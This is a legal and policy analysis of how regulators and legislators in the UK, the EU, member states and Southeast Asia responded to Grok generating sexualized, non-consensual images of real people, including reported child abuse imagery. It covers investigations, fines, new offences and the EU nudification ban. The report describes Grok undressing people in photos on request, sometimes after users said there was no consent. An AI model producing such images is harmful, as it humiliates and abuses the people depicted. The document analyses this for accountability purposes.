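Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom judges a platform by its systems. It decides whether X did enough to protect people in the UK from illegal content, and does not tell X which pictures to delete.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), named after the company that provides X, lists the duties at issue. X had to assess the risk of users encountering illegal content and take proportionate measures to keep them from encountering "priority" illegal content, which includes CSAM and non-consensual intimate images. It also had to minimise how long such content stayed up and remove it swiftly once aware of it. These duties took effect in March 2025, nine months before the surge.

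The duty to assess risk may be the most awkward for X. A platform must update its assessment before making any significant change to its service, as Ofcom (2026) noted when it opened the case. Opening the editing tool to everybody in December was surely such a change, so X should have considered beforehand how people might misuse it, as some already had in May 2025. If X did not update its assessment, Ofcom could find a breach without classifying any images.

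The public cannot tell whether X completed the required assessment. Ofcom confirmed in a freedom of information response of 4 February, *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act* (2026), that it had not penalised X over this duty. It refused to disclose whether X had submitted an assessment, because the law restricts what it can reveal about a company it regulates. Platforms must complete these assessments but need not send them to Ofcom unless it asks.

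X was unusually well placed to prevent these images, although it can fairly argue that "proportionate" does not mean perfect and that no filter catches everything. The images came from Grok, a tool built into X's own service, so X could have checked them before they appeared, without searching through everything its users posted.

Ofcom has to follow a fixed procedure, which starts with gathering evidence. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe X broke the law, it issues a provisional notice of contravention, which sets out its views and the evidence for them. X can then respond in full before Ofcom makes a final decision.

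The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so a company with £2 billion in such revenue could be fined up to £200 million. Ofcom can also order a company to fix the problem. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, it can ask a court to order advertisers and payment providers to withdraw from a platform, or internet providers to block it. Ofcom has stressed that the law sets a high bar for such orders, and a block looks unlikely here because X restricted Grok's public account within days.

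### The opening of the case

Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday 9 January to explain how it was protecting users in the UK. X replied by the deadline. Ofcom assessed the reply over the weekend and opened a formal investigation on Monday 12 January.

X announced its main restrictions on Grok two days later. On 15 January Ofcom called them "a welcome development" but said its investigation would continue, because it still wanted to know what had gone wrong. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, says the restrictions reduce the risk of future breaches, while Ofcom is examining what X did before the launch and immediately after it, and probably why the restrictions were not part of the original design. That must be right, since later restrictions do not change whether X had already broken the law.

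The following week Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information. Ofcom can fine a company just for answering such a request late, incompletely or inaccurately.

### Why the case covers X and not xAI

Ofcom also considered investigating xAI, which had answered its questions by 9 January too. In an update on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained why it had not done so. The Act broadly covers services on which users see each other's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot falls outside it altogether if all of the following are true:

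- people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users;
- it does not search multiple websites or databases to produce its answers;
- it cannot generate pornographic content.

Even when the Act covers a chatbot, much of what the chatbot makes may fall outside it. Images created without searching the internet are generally covered only if they are pornographic or if other users of the service can see them. The provider must keep children away from the pornographic images.

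AI-made content that users share on a platform falls under the same rules as content made by people, according to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026). Suppose a man has Grok undress a colleague in a photo. If he asks in a thread on X, those rules apply because other users can see the result. If he uses Grok's own website and keeps the picture to himself, the duties on illegal content do not apply to xAI, though they do apply to X if he later uploads the picture there.

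xAI could still face a narrower investigation. Services that publish pornography must use highly effective age checks, and in February Ofcom was considering whether to investigate xAI's compliance with that rule. It had already fined an AI nudification site for lacking proper age checks. Such a case would help to keep children from seeing the pictures, but it would do nothing for the women in them.

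In its February update, Ofcom said that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, but it was still demanding answers from xAI about the risks. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, slightly overstates this by summarising the update as a decision that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction.

The gap matters because safeguards stayed weakest on Grok's website and app after January. It also excludes much of the clearest evidence of crime from Ofcom's case. For example, the images of girls that the Internet Watch Foundation considered illegal were found on a dark-web forum, not on X. The case therefore depends mostly on the pictures Grok posted publicly. Many of these showed adults in underwear or bikinis, and Ofcom may have to decide how many of them X should have recognised as illegal.

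### The behavioural audit

On 17 February, Ofcom also announced that it would test X and Grok itself in a behavioural audit in February and March. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026), Ofcom's researchers would use accounts and devices that the regulator managed. This would let them see what X showed a user in Britain without relying on the company's description.

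Ofcom planned a separate audit of Instagram, Facebook, X and Telegram in August. In its *Transparency notice* (2026) for that audit, Ofcom said it would tightly control all activity to keep the researchers safe and minimise contact with the platforms' users. Similar precautions would have made sense for Grok, since a researcher who publicly asked it to undress a stranger would have added to the abuse.

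Ofcom does not appear to have published the audit's results, how many requests its researchers made or what they asked for. Because the audit began a month after X tightened its rules, it could show how well the new safeguards worked for British users, but not how Grok behaved at New Year. To establish that, Ofcom needs X's records or material that others collected at the time.

### The fault Ofcom reported in October

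Ofcom has made public only one specific fault in this case, in an update on 14 October. It found that, in certain circumstances, accounts that X had not verified as belonging to adults could get past the age gate X puts on some pornography. X fixed this immediately after Ofcom raised it.

Ofcom stressed that this fault was "not directly related" to the reports about Grok that had led to the investigation. The fault occurred only under specific conditions. It concerned whether children could see pornography on X, whoever had made it, so it is not evidence that X broke the law by letting Grok undress people. X's repair did not settle that question either, and Ofcom did not rule that the fault itself was a breach.

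Ofcom set aside the parts of the case about protecting children from seeing harmful content, because X had fixed the problem. It made no findings on them and may return to them if new information emerges. The case still covers X's duties on intimate images of adults and its duty to keep the platform free of child sexual abuse material, which is illegal whoever sees it.

Ofcom said the narrower scope would help it progress "in a timely and efficient way". That seems sensible, since most of the public anger was about the people in the pictures. But it also means Ofcom may never rule on whether children could see pornographic Grok images on X in January, which was one of its reasons for opening the case.

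Ofcom also promised a further update "later this year". On 2 December its case page still had the October text. The investigation was open, and Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice. X would have a right to respond to any such notice, so a final decision in 2026 is very unlikely.

In May, X made formal commitments to Ofcom on illegal hate and terrorist content. Digital Policy Alert includes them in its timeline of the Grok case, so a reader could easily mistake them for a settlement of that case.

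### Criticism of Ofcom's pace

Ofcom took one week to open the investigation, and almost eleven months later it had not reached even a provisional decision. In January it called the case "a matter of the highest priority". In February it warned that such investigations take time, "typically months", and argued that a fair process makes its decisions robust enough to "stick".

Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, defended the regulator before MPs on 20 October, six days after the update. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he said that before his appointment he had heard a lot about Ofcom being seen as slow or legalistic. He accepted that it needed to change this perception, partly through better communication and ultimately through its performance. But he said its staff had been busy writing the codes against which it measures companies, and that this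 work looks like inactivity from outside. He also said Ofcom would not take "stupid risk profiles on key legal cases".

Ofcom does risk having its decisions challenged in court. Cheshire told the MPs that Ofcom's head of legal was in court that week against 50 lawyers from Meta, TikTok and X. On 30 October the three companies lost a challenge to Ofcom's demands for data about how they moderate content, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. It is unclear whether those demands related to Grok. But companies that go to court over a request for data will probably also contest a large fine, and a court might overturn a careless decision.

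Cheshire's other remarks are less convincing as a defence. He named X among the good early examples of companies changing their behaviour, but that could refer to its commitments on hate and terrorist content, its age gate or Grok. He also asked what Grok had done with nudification and answered, "Until we got into the investigation, we did not know; it just appeared." The practice had been in the news since May 2025, though the December tool may have surprised Ofcom. His answer also points to a weakness in the system. Platforms don't have to submit their risk assessments unless Ofcom asks, so Ofcom can easily learn about a dangerous feature at the same time as everybody else.

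Some of the people who shaped the Act think Ofcom's main problem is caution about its powers. They gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on 3 November, in a session about the Act in general. The witnesses had not yet had a chance to correct the transcript, the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026). Sir Jeremy Wright, a former minister who oversaw the original proposals, said the Act "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take". Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the draft law, accused Ofcom of misreading the Act. He said Ofcom denies that platforms must proactively look for illegal content, although the Act requires them to prevent people from encountering it.

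This disagreement could affect X's case. If the law mainly requires platforms to remove what users report, X can defend itself by showing that it dealt with reports quickly. If the law also requires prevention, X has to explain why Grok could publish the pictures. Ofcom's description of the case includes the duty to prevent, so Ofcom does not seem to have adopted the weaker reading here. Even a regulator reluctant to make platforms scan everything users post could expect X to check what its own tool produces.

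Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work helped inspire the Act, was more patient with the regulator. She told the same committee that Ofcom had concentrated on measures the Act mentions explicitly, such as takedown systems and age checks, but that enforcement was only just beginning.

Ofcom's caution is reasonable for a final decision, but it does less to justify having no provisional view after almost eleven months. This is particularly true of the risk assessment, which Ofcom should be able to judge largely from X's documents. The delay probably did limited harm on X, where far fewer such images were appearing. But other companies with image generators still do not know what Ofcom thinks the law required X to do before launching the tool.

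### The Information Commissioner's investigation

The ICO is investigating whether X and xAI misused people's personal data. A photo of a recognisable person is personal data, and companies must process it lawfully, fairly and transparently. On 7 January the ICO confirmed that it had contacted both companies, and on 3 February it announced formal investigations into them (ICO, 2026). It is examining how Grok used people's data to make sexualized images, and whether the companies built adequate safeguards into Grok's design.

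The ICO's investigation can examine things that Ofcom's cannot. It includes xAI, and data protection law applies whether Grok made a picture on X or on its own website. The ICO also does not have to show that a picture meets the criminal definition of an intimate image, so a woman whose photo a stranger had altered could have a valid complaint even if the result was not explicit enough to be a crime.

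For these reasons the ICO's route may be the easier one. The law firm Macfarlanes calls it "arguably the more straightforward regulatory path" in its commentary *X marks the spot* (2026). It could still fail, because the companies could argue that the user decided what to do with the photo and should bear the responsibility. The ICO would then have to show what the companies themselves were obliged to do, which is probably why it is looking at their technical design choices.

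The ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. When the ICO opened the case, it said it had not reached a view on whether there was enough evidence of a breach and would not comment further while it investigated.

### Changes to the law

The British government used the controversy to speed up some changes already under way and to add others. Most are in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law at the end of April.

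| Subject | What changed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult without consent | Became a crime | In force since 6 February 2026 |
| Nudification tools | Making or supplying one became a crime, with up to three years in prison | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| Tools for making child sexual abuse images | Making, possessing or supplying one is to be a crime, with up to five years in prison | Not in force as of late August 2026 |
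| Reported intimate images | Platforms must remove them within 48 hours | Included in the 2026 Act |
| AI chatbots | Ministers may extend the Online Safety Act to them | Needs further regulations |

Parliament had approved the first of these offences in 2025, but ministers had not brought it into force. *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), by the media law firm Wiggin, says that critics accused the government of acting too slowly and that the Grok controversy prompted it to act. Ministers signed *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) on 15 January, the day after X announced its restrictions.

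During the surge, it was already illegal to share an intimate image of an adult without consent, but the offence of asking for one to be made did not yet apply. The ban on requests suits Grok because users typed a request and the software generated the image, so a ban on creating images alone would have invited arguments about who had created them.

The government also wanted platforms to do more about this crime. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), sent by the two ministers on 23 February, proposed making both creating such images and requesting them priority offences under the Online Safety Act. Platforms would then have to take measures to prevent users from encountering such content. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

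The ban on nudification tools is aimed at the companies behind them. Ministers had already announced it in their strategy on violence against women and girls, so Grok was not the only reason for it. *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 99* (2026) covers a tool if a reasonable person would consider that it was made or supplied to generate intimate images. A company has a defence if it proves that it took "all reasonable steps" to stop people from using the tool on others without their consent. If the company is guilty, so are any directors who consented to or connived at the offence.

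An app that exists only to undress people in photos clearly meets that test. Grok is a harder case because most of its functions have nothing to do with nudity. A prosecutor could point to its "spicy" setting and to the tests in which it undressed people after the user had said they did not consent. xAI would probably reply that it supplies a general-purpose assistant and has added filters. The offence cannot apply to the January images, which predate it. Prosecutors might also struggle to prosecute xAI, an American company, because the section covers conduct abroad only by UK nationals and organisations formed under UK law. They would have to argue that xAI supplied the tool in England or Wales.

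The planned offence in *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Part 5* (2026) is even less likely to cover Grok, because it applies to tools made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images.

The change most relevant to Ofcom's difficulty with xAI is also the least complete, because it depends on further regulations. The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says the technology secretary can now make regulations that bring unregulated chatbots under the Online Safety Act and require them to reduce the risks from illegal AI-made content. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) also predicts that the government will make the change through such secondary legislation. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* (2026) says the Act also created an offence of supplying a chatbot that produces certain banned content, but the factsheet's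 section on AI lists only the power to make regulations.

The man in Leeds commits a crime if he uses Grok's website to make an intimate image of his colleague without her consent. But until ministers use that power, Ofcom cannot enforce the illegal-content duties against xAI for making the image.

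## What the European Union and its member states did

The European Commission began investigating X under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 26 January 2026 over Grok's sexualized images. By early December it had not fined X or announced preliminary findings. France and Ireland had opened their own cases, and a Dutch court had ordered xAI to stop Grok from undressing people. On 2 December an EU ban on AI systems that make fake intimate images took effect, but the ban does not cover most pictures of people in bikinis, which caused much of the outcry in January.

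### What the Digital Services Act asked of X

The DSA puts its heaviest duties on very large platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. X is one of them. Articles 34 and 35 require these platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Systemic risks are harms that a service could cause on a large scale, such as the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and serious damage to people's physical or mental well-being.

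A platform has to repeat this assessment every year, and also before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on its risks. If X plans to let every user edit every photo on the platform, it should first work out who might misuse the tool and whom that would hurt, then decide what filters the tool needs.

This list of risks is broader than the one in Ofcom's case, which concerns illegal content and may depend on how many of the pictures were illegal. The Commission can also ask whether X foresaw that strangers would use Grok to humiliate women, even if a particular picture broke no law.

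### The Commission's case against X

On 8 January the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, including messages, test results and other records that might show what the company knew when it opened the editing tool to everyone. The Commission did not accuse X of anything in the order.

The Commission had already sent X a request for information on 19 September 2025 that included questions about antisemitic posts by Grok's account, according to the press release reproduced by IT-Online. X therefore knew three months before the December launch that the Commission saw Grok's output as a matter for the DSA. That weakens any argument that Grok fell outside X's duties, although a request for information is not a ruling.

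The formal proceedings began on 26 January. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out what it is examining:

- whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to well-being;
- whether X made an extra risk assessment of Grok's features and sent it to the Commission before launching them.

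The Commission must already know whether it received such an assessment, so any dispute will probably be about whether X was required to submit one. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) describes the assessment as something X will now have to produce. But the Commission's wording puts the deadline before the launch, so if X never made the assessment, it has already missed the deadline.

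On the same day, the Commission extended a December 2023 investigation into how X chooses which posts to show people, an issue largely separate from the undressing images.

Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the investigation would determine whether X had met its legal obligations. She added that the rights of women and children should not be "collateral damage" of X's services (LexisNexis, 2026).

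The Commission opened its investigation even though X had announced its main restrictions on Grok twelve days earlier. It wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised", exposing people in the EU to serious harm. Later restrictions cannot undo that harm or replace an assessment that was due before the launch. The restrictions also left large gaps, since AI Forensics found that people could still make sexualized images with Grok on 20 January. Bellissens reports that the Commission said it could impose measures during the investigation if X did not change its service significantly, so it probably did not think the problem was solved.

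### How far the case has got

The Commission described the later stages of a DSA case on 3 December 2026, when it announced preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). After preliminary findings, the company may read the investigation file and reply in writing, while the Commission consults a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can adopt a non-compliance decision and fine the provider up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a provider with a turnover of €3 billion, the maximum would be €180 million. The limit would be far higher if the Commission could count SpaceX's turnover as well as X's.

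The Commission has not issued preliminary findings in the Grok case. It could end the case without a fine by accepting commitments from X to fix the problems.

The Commission has gone ten months without findings, which is not slow by its standards. It took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings in the Meta case, which it opened in April 2024. Its first fine against X took two years.

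The Commission's findings on Meta suggest how it might argue against X. The Commission faulted Meta for analysing the risk of scams too superficially and doing too little about it, even though Meta had identified the risk in its first four annual reports. A platform that omitted a risk from its reports would seem to be in a weaker position.

### The €120 million fine for other breaches

The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, a few weeks before the surge in sexualized images. The fine was unrelated to the images and concerned deceptive design, a lack of transparency about advertising, and poor access to data for researchers. The deceptive design was X's blue checkmarks, which regulators said could expose users to scams (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

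In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for correcting those breaches. dpa-AFX's *EU-Verfahren* (2026) makes clear that the plan followed the earlier fine. The headline of MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) could easily be misread to mean that the Commission had approved X's changes to Grok.

X is nevertheless asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X in court. A senior department official accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU had a sovereign right to make laws protecting its citizens.

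If the court in this dispute accepted that the Commission cannot apply the DSA to X at all, the Grok investigation would fail too. That seems unlikely, because X offers its service to people throughout the EU. But a narrower defeat, for example over how the Commission calculated the fine or handled the evidence, could make the Commission more cautious in the Grok case. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, says that the US administration is putting intense pressure on European regulators to enforce the DSA less. No direct evidence shows that this pressure has delayed the Grok case, and such cases usually take long enough to explain the wait.

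### What X's own risk reports left out

Suzanne Vergnolle, a legal scholar, has studied how X carried out its duty to assess risks. She summarised her findings on 3 December 2026, when the full study had not yet been published, and offered to send it to people who asked.

Vergnolle found that X had produced three annual risk reports and that none of them mentioned Grok as a potential risk. The DSA covers a platform's own service and its "related systems", so X might argue that it could leave Grok out as a separate product from another company. Vergnolle examined the corporate and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok comes in three variants. In her view, Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and X should have assessed it either way.

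Her conclusion is very persuasive for Grok's account on X, which posts pictures in reply to users and often uses photos that other users have posted there. It would make little sense for X to assess the risk of a stranger uploading a fake nude while ignoring a built-in tool that can make one. Grok's separate website is a harder case because people can use it without visiting X. AI Forensics thought the DSA did not apply to the website.

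X might also say, fairly, that any report finished before December 2025 could not have assessed the tool it launched that month. That defence covers only the December tool. Grok had been making images since August 2024, and journalists reported in May 2025 that people were using it to undress women. Annual reports can also miss new features, which is why there is a duty to make an extra assessment before a risky launch.

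Vergnolle also criticises how X dealt with child sexual abuse material (CSAM). X's reports mostly treated protecting minors as a matter of checking ages and controlling children's access to the platform, which overlooks children who have never used X but whose photos someone else uploads. One report called CSAM a "highly adversarial area", meaning that offenders try to defeat the controls, but still concluded that X was managing the risk and rated its spread as a "low risk item".

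X's low rating is more reasonable than it sounds if it describes the risk that remained after X applied its controls. The rating would then depend on how well those controls worked, and the main one could recognise only known images, according to one of The Washington Post's sources. The rating may therefore have been defensible for known images but badly wrong for new AI-made ones.

Some of Vergnolle's other claims need more caution. She writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images, but this figure is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which did not apply a legal test. This weakens her argument, because she presents the case as one where the content's illegality is "least in doubt". Her claim that Grok's safeguards were not missing by accident rests partly on press reports about xAI's small safety team and on allegations in lawsuits. Her findings about the risk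 reports do not depend on these claims, since anyone can check whether X mentioned Grok in the reports.

### France, Ireland and the Netherlands

Paris prosecutors confirmed on 2 January that they were investigating the Grok images. Unlike the Commission, which can fine a company, they can bring criminal charges. On 3 February investigators searched X's offices in Paris. Musk called the search a "political attack".

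Beyond poor filters, the prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report of 21 March that Vergnolle cites. Musk commented on the search before that report appeared, so his comment is not a response to this suspicion.

Some public facts fit the prosecutors' theory, such as Musk's own bikini picture and his boast about Grok's app-store rankings. But he may have just found the pictures funny and enjoyed attention he had not planned. He also had reasons to avoid the publicity, which brought lawsuits, investigations and temporary bans in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines. To prove the theory, prosecutors would probably need messages in which he or his staff discussed the scandal as a way to raise the company's value. They could show without secret documents that Musk helped to popularise the bikini pictures, but that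 would be weak evidence of his motive.

Irish regulators are involved because X has its European headquarters in Dublin. The media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, worked closely with the Commission to prepare the DSA case, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. In February the privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, opened an inquiry into X's use of personal data in Grok's sexualized images. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, the regulator in the country where a company has its European base normally leads cases for the whole EU.

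The Irish inquiry, like the British privacy investigation, can consider any picture of a recognisable person, regardless of how much clothing the picture shows them wearing. The maximum fine under the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The quickest result came from a Dutch court, which in March ordered xAI to stop Grok from making undressed pictures of people without their consent, with daily penalties if the company did not comply. Judges in a case like this can act fast because they only have to decide whether the harm is likely to continue and whether the company can do more to prevent it. They do not have to establish what X wrote in its risk reports or what managers knew in December.

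xAI could obey a national order with a geoblock, but that would not stop users in other countries from making undressed images of Dutch women. The Commission's case could bring changes across the EU, but it had produced none by December.

### The EU ban on nudification systems

The EU added the ban to a law meant to loosen regulation. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and to postpone some of its rules. The proposal did not change the Act's list of forbidden practices. Several governments and groups in the European Parliament then asked to add intimate deepfakes and CSAM to that list, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

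Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*). The vote covered both the delays and the nudification ban, so the abstentions do not show that 174 members had doubts about the ban. The package became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July. The new prohibitions have applied since 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

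The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) lists three prohibited acts. Two concern providers, the companies that develop AI systems and offer them in the EU, and the other concerns deployers, who use a system in their work.

| Who | Prohibited act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Offering a system whose purpose is to make non-consensual intimate material or CSAM | An app sold for undressing people in photos |
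| Provider | Offering a system that can foreseeably make such material, without reasonable safety measures | A general chatbot that undresses people when asked |
| Deployer | Using an AI system in order to make such material | A website owner who makes fake nudes of actors to sell |

The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, as *Prohibited AI Practices* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows. Someone who uses AI to undress a colleague in an image for his own amusement is therefore not a deployer. *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual 'nudifier apps'*, by Heinz and Batista Cabanas, is wrong to suggest that the ban covers users in general, and criminal law has to deal with most of them.

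The ban also defines intimate material narrowly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) covers realistic pictures, videos and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Intimate parts include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The regulation expressly excludes partly nude pictures that reveal none of these. It also excludes cartoonish images and edits to an existing nude photo that do not make it more revealing.

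Most bikini pictures would therefore be lawful under the ban, even if a stranger made them to humiliate somebody. The ban might cover some of the pictures that Grok posted on X, such as those with transparent clothing, but it would not apply to a large part of what AI Forensics and the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted in January. The CSAM prohibition has a similar limit, because it takes its definition from a 2011 directive that is mainly about sexually explicit conduct and sexual organs.

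A narrow definition is sensible because a ban on every revealing picture would create problems for clothes shops that let customers try on swimwear virtually. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, supported a ban but warned that it must not cover legitimate uses. The final text protects medical images, virtual try-on tools and authorised safety tests.

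### What counts as a reasonable safety measure

The second act in the table is the one that matters for Grok, because xAI can say that Grok's purpose is to answer questions and make all kinds of pictures. The ban then applies only if the forbidden images are both a foreseeable result that people can reproduce without significant technical changes and one against which the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

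The regulation's examples of such safeguards include removing harmful material from the training data, training the model to refuse, checking requests before the system answers them, scanning the results, watching for abuse, and letting people report it. The company has to choose measures that are reasonable for its own system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce the chance that the system will produce them.

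A company's safeguards do not have to be perfect, but they must account for misuse it could reasonably foresee, including attempts to get around them. If the company discovers misuse or receives reports of it, it must correct the problem. SpaceXSI's defence that "bad actors" deliberately evaded its filters would therefore help it only if their methods were hard to anticipate or if it fixed the weakness afterwards.

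Grok would probably have failed this test in January for truly intimate images. Press reports had made the misuse foreseeable, and anyone could reproduce it by typing a short request. AI Forensics also found full nudity in private Grok output. The best evidence about the state of the art is that ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every request in the Reuters test. This evidence is imperfect here because Reuters asked for sexualized pictures of people in general, and many of these may not have shown intimate parts.

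The ban did not exist in January, so it applies only to Grok's behaviour since 2 December. Systems that were available long before then, such as Grok, evidently have to comply too, because Parliament gave companies until that date to bring their systems into line. This is so even though the law describes the offence partly as "placing on the market", which technically means making a system available for the first time.

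SpaceXSI says it now screens every prompt and every image. If the screening works, Grok may be lawful. In June, WIRED found realistic nude pictures of celebrities on Grok's website. If the requests that produced them still worked in December, the company would have a serious problem. Nobody has published a systematic test since the ban took effect.

### Who would enforce the ban against Grok

A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*. A company with a turnover of €3 billion could therefore be fined up to €210 million. Under the AI Act, small and medium-sized firms face whichever limit is lower, so a nudification app maker with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €70,000.

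National authorities will handle many cases, but the Commission would supervise Grok. The new law gives the Commission power over AI systems built into very large platforms. The Commission's AI Office also supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which should include Grok's website and app.

Putting the Commission in charge of both the DSA and the AI Act avoids contradictory decisions but creates two difficulties. When an AI system is part of a very large platform, the Commission is supposed to start from the platform's own DSA risk assessments. X's reports did not mention Grok, so the Commission may have little to start from. It also needs the company's agreement before it can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other, and X has no obvious reason to let it use documents from the DSA case in a case under the AI Act.

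### Did Europe need a new law?

Supporters of the ban say it fills a gap. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate it, told Heinz and Batista Cabanas that people saw "a lacuna in the law" on deepfakes. The AI Act had only required companies and users to label them. The GDPR regulates personal data but does not mention deepfakes, and a 2024 directive on violence against women does not specifically target the apps that make them. According to the article, the DSA requires platforms to remove deepfakes only once they know about them.

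Vergnolle questions whether new rules are better than vigorously enforcing the old ones. If X had properly assessed Grok before the December launch, as she believes the DSA required, the scandal might have been prevented. She fears that if the Commission cannot secure real consequences here, it will also struggle with more contested harms such as disinformation and addictive design.

Vergnolle has the better argument about the pictures on X. Platforms do not have to remove a user's post until they know about it, but the duties in Articles 34 and 35 apply before anybody has complained. Those duties also cover the bikini pictures that the new ban leaves out. A platform that ignored them might also ignore a ban, unless it expected the Commission to act.

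McNamara's argument is much stronger for tools outside the very large platforms. A small website that only undresses people in pictures has no duty under the DSA to assess systemic risks. The DSA also mainly concerns the spread of content, so it does little about a picture that someone makes in an app and keeps on their phone. The ban applies directly to the company that supplied the tool.

| Law | Grok's account on X | Grok's website and app | Bikini pictures of adults | Maximum fine |
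|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Covered | Doubtful | Covered as a risk to women's safety and well-being | 6% of turnover |
| GDPR | Covered | Covered | Covered if the person is recognisable | €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| AI Act ban, from 2 December 2026 | Covered | Covered | Mostly not covered | €35 million or 7% of turnover |

The ban will need enforcement too. The Commission began consulting on draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and will accept comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Companies therefore must comply before the guidelines are final. The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026). One day after the ban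 began, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites. One day is too short to judge the law, but these sites should be much easier cases for regulators than Grok because they have no other purpose.

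## What governments outside Europe did

Some governments outside Europe acted sooner and more drastically than any in Europe, but several soon accepted promises from X or xAI. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026, and all three had begun restoring access by about 1 February. India threatened X's legal protection for what users post, and Brazil ordered X to fix Grok after testing it. In the United States, California demanded that xAI stop, but a federal duty for platforms to remove intimate images did not apply until May.

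### The blocks in Southeast Asia

On Saturday 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Its communications ministry relied on a 2020 regulation about private companies that run online services. Article 9 requires these companies to ensure that their systems do not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited material, according to VOI's *Komdigi Temporarily Blocks Access to Grok*. Because the article covers facilitating such material, the ministry did not have to show that X or xAI had chosen to make any particular picture.

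Alexander Sabar, who oversees online content at the ministry, said its initial findings showed that Grok lacked effective safeguards against pornographic images based on real photos of Indonesian residents. Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026) quotes his statement but does not describe how the ministry tested Grok.

Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent formal notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January. It demanded safeguards against images that might break Malaysian law, including a ban on sending obscene or grossly offensive material over a network. X replied on 7 and 9 January. Wong (2026), in *Grok restricted in Malaysia as X fails to implement safeguards*, reports that the MCMC rejected the replies because they relied mainly on users to report offending images. The regulator restricted Grok on 11 January.

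The MCMC's objection was sound, because the harm had begun by the time anyone could report a picture that Grok had posted in a thread.

The Philippines announced a block on 15 January and imposed it the next day. Officials ordered internet providers to cut off Grok under the Cybercrime Prevention Act, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Philippines Joins Regional Action to Address Concerns Over Generative AI Tools* (2026). X had already announced its worldwide restrictions on 14 January, so the Philippine block cannot have prompted them.

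| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block began | 10 January | 11 January | 16 January |
| Law cited | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Cybercrime Prevention Act |
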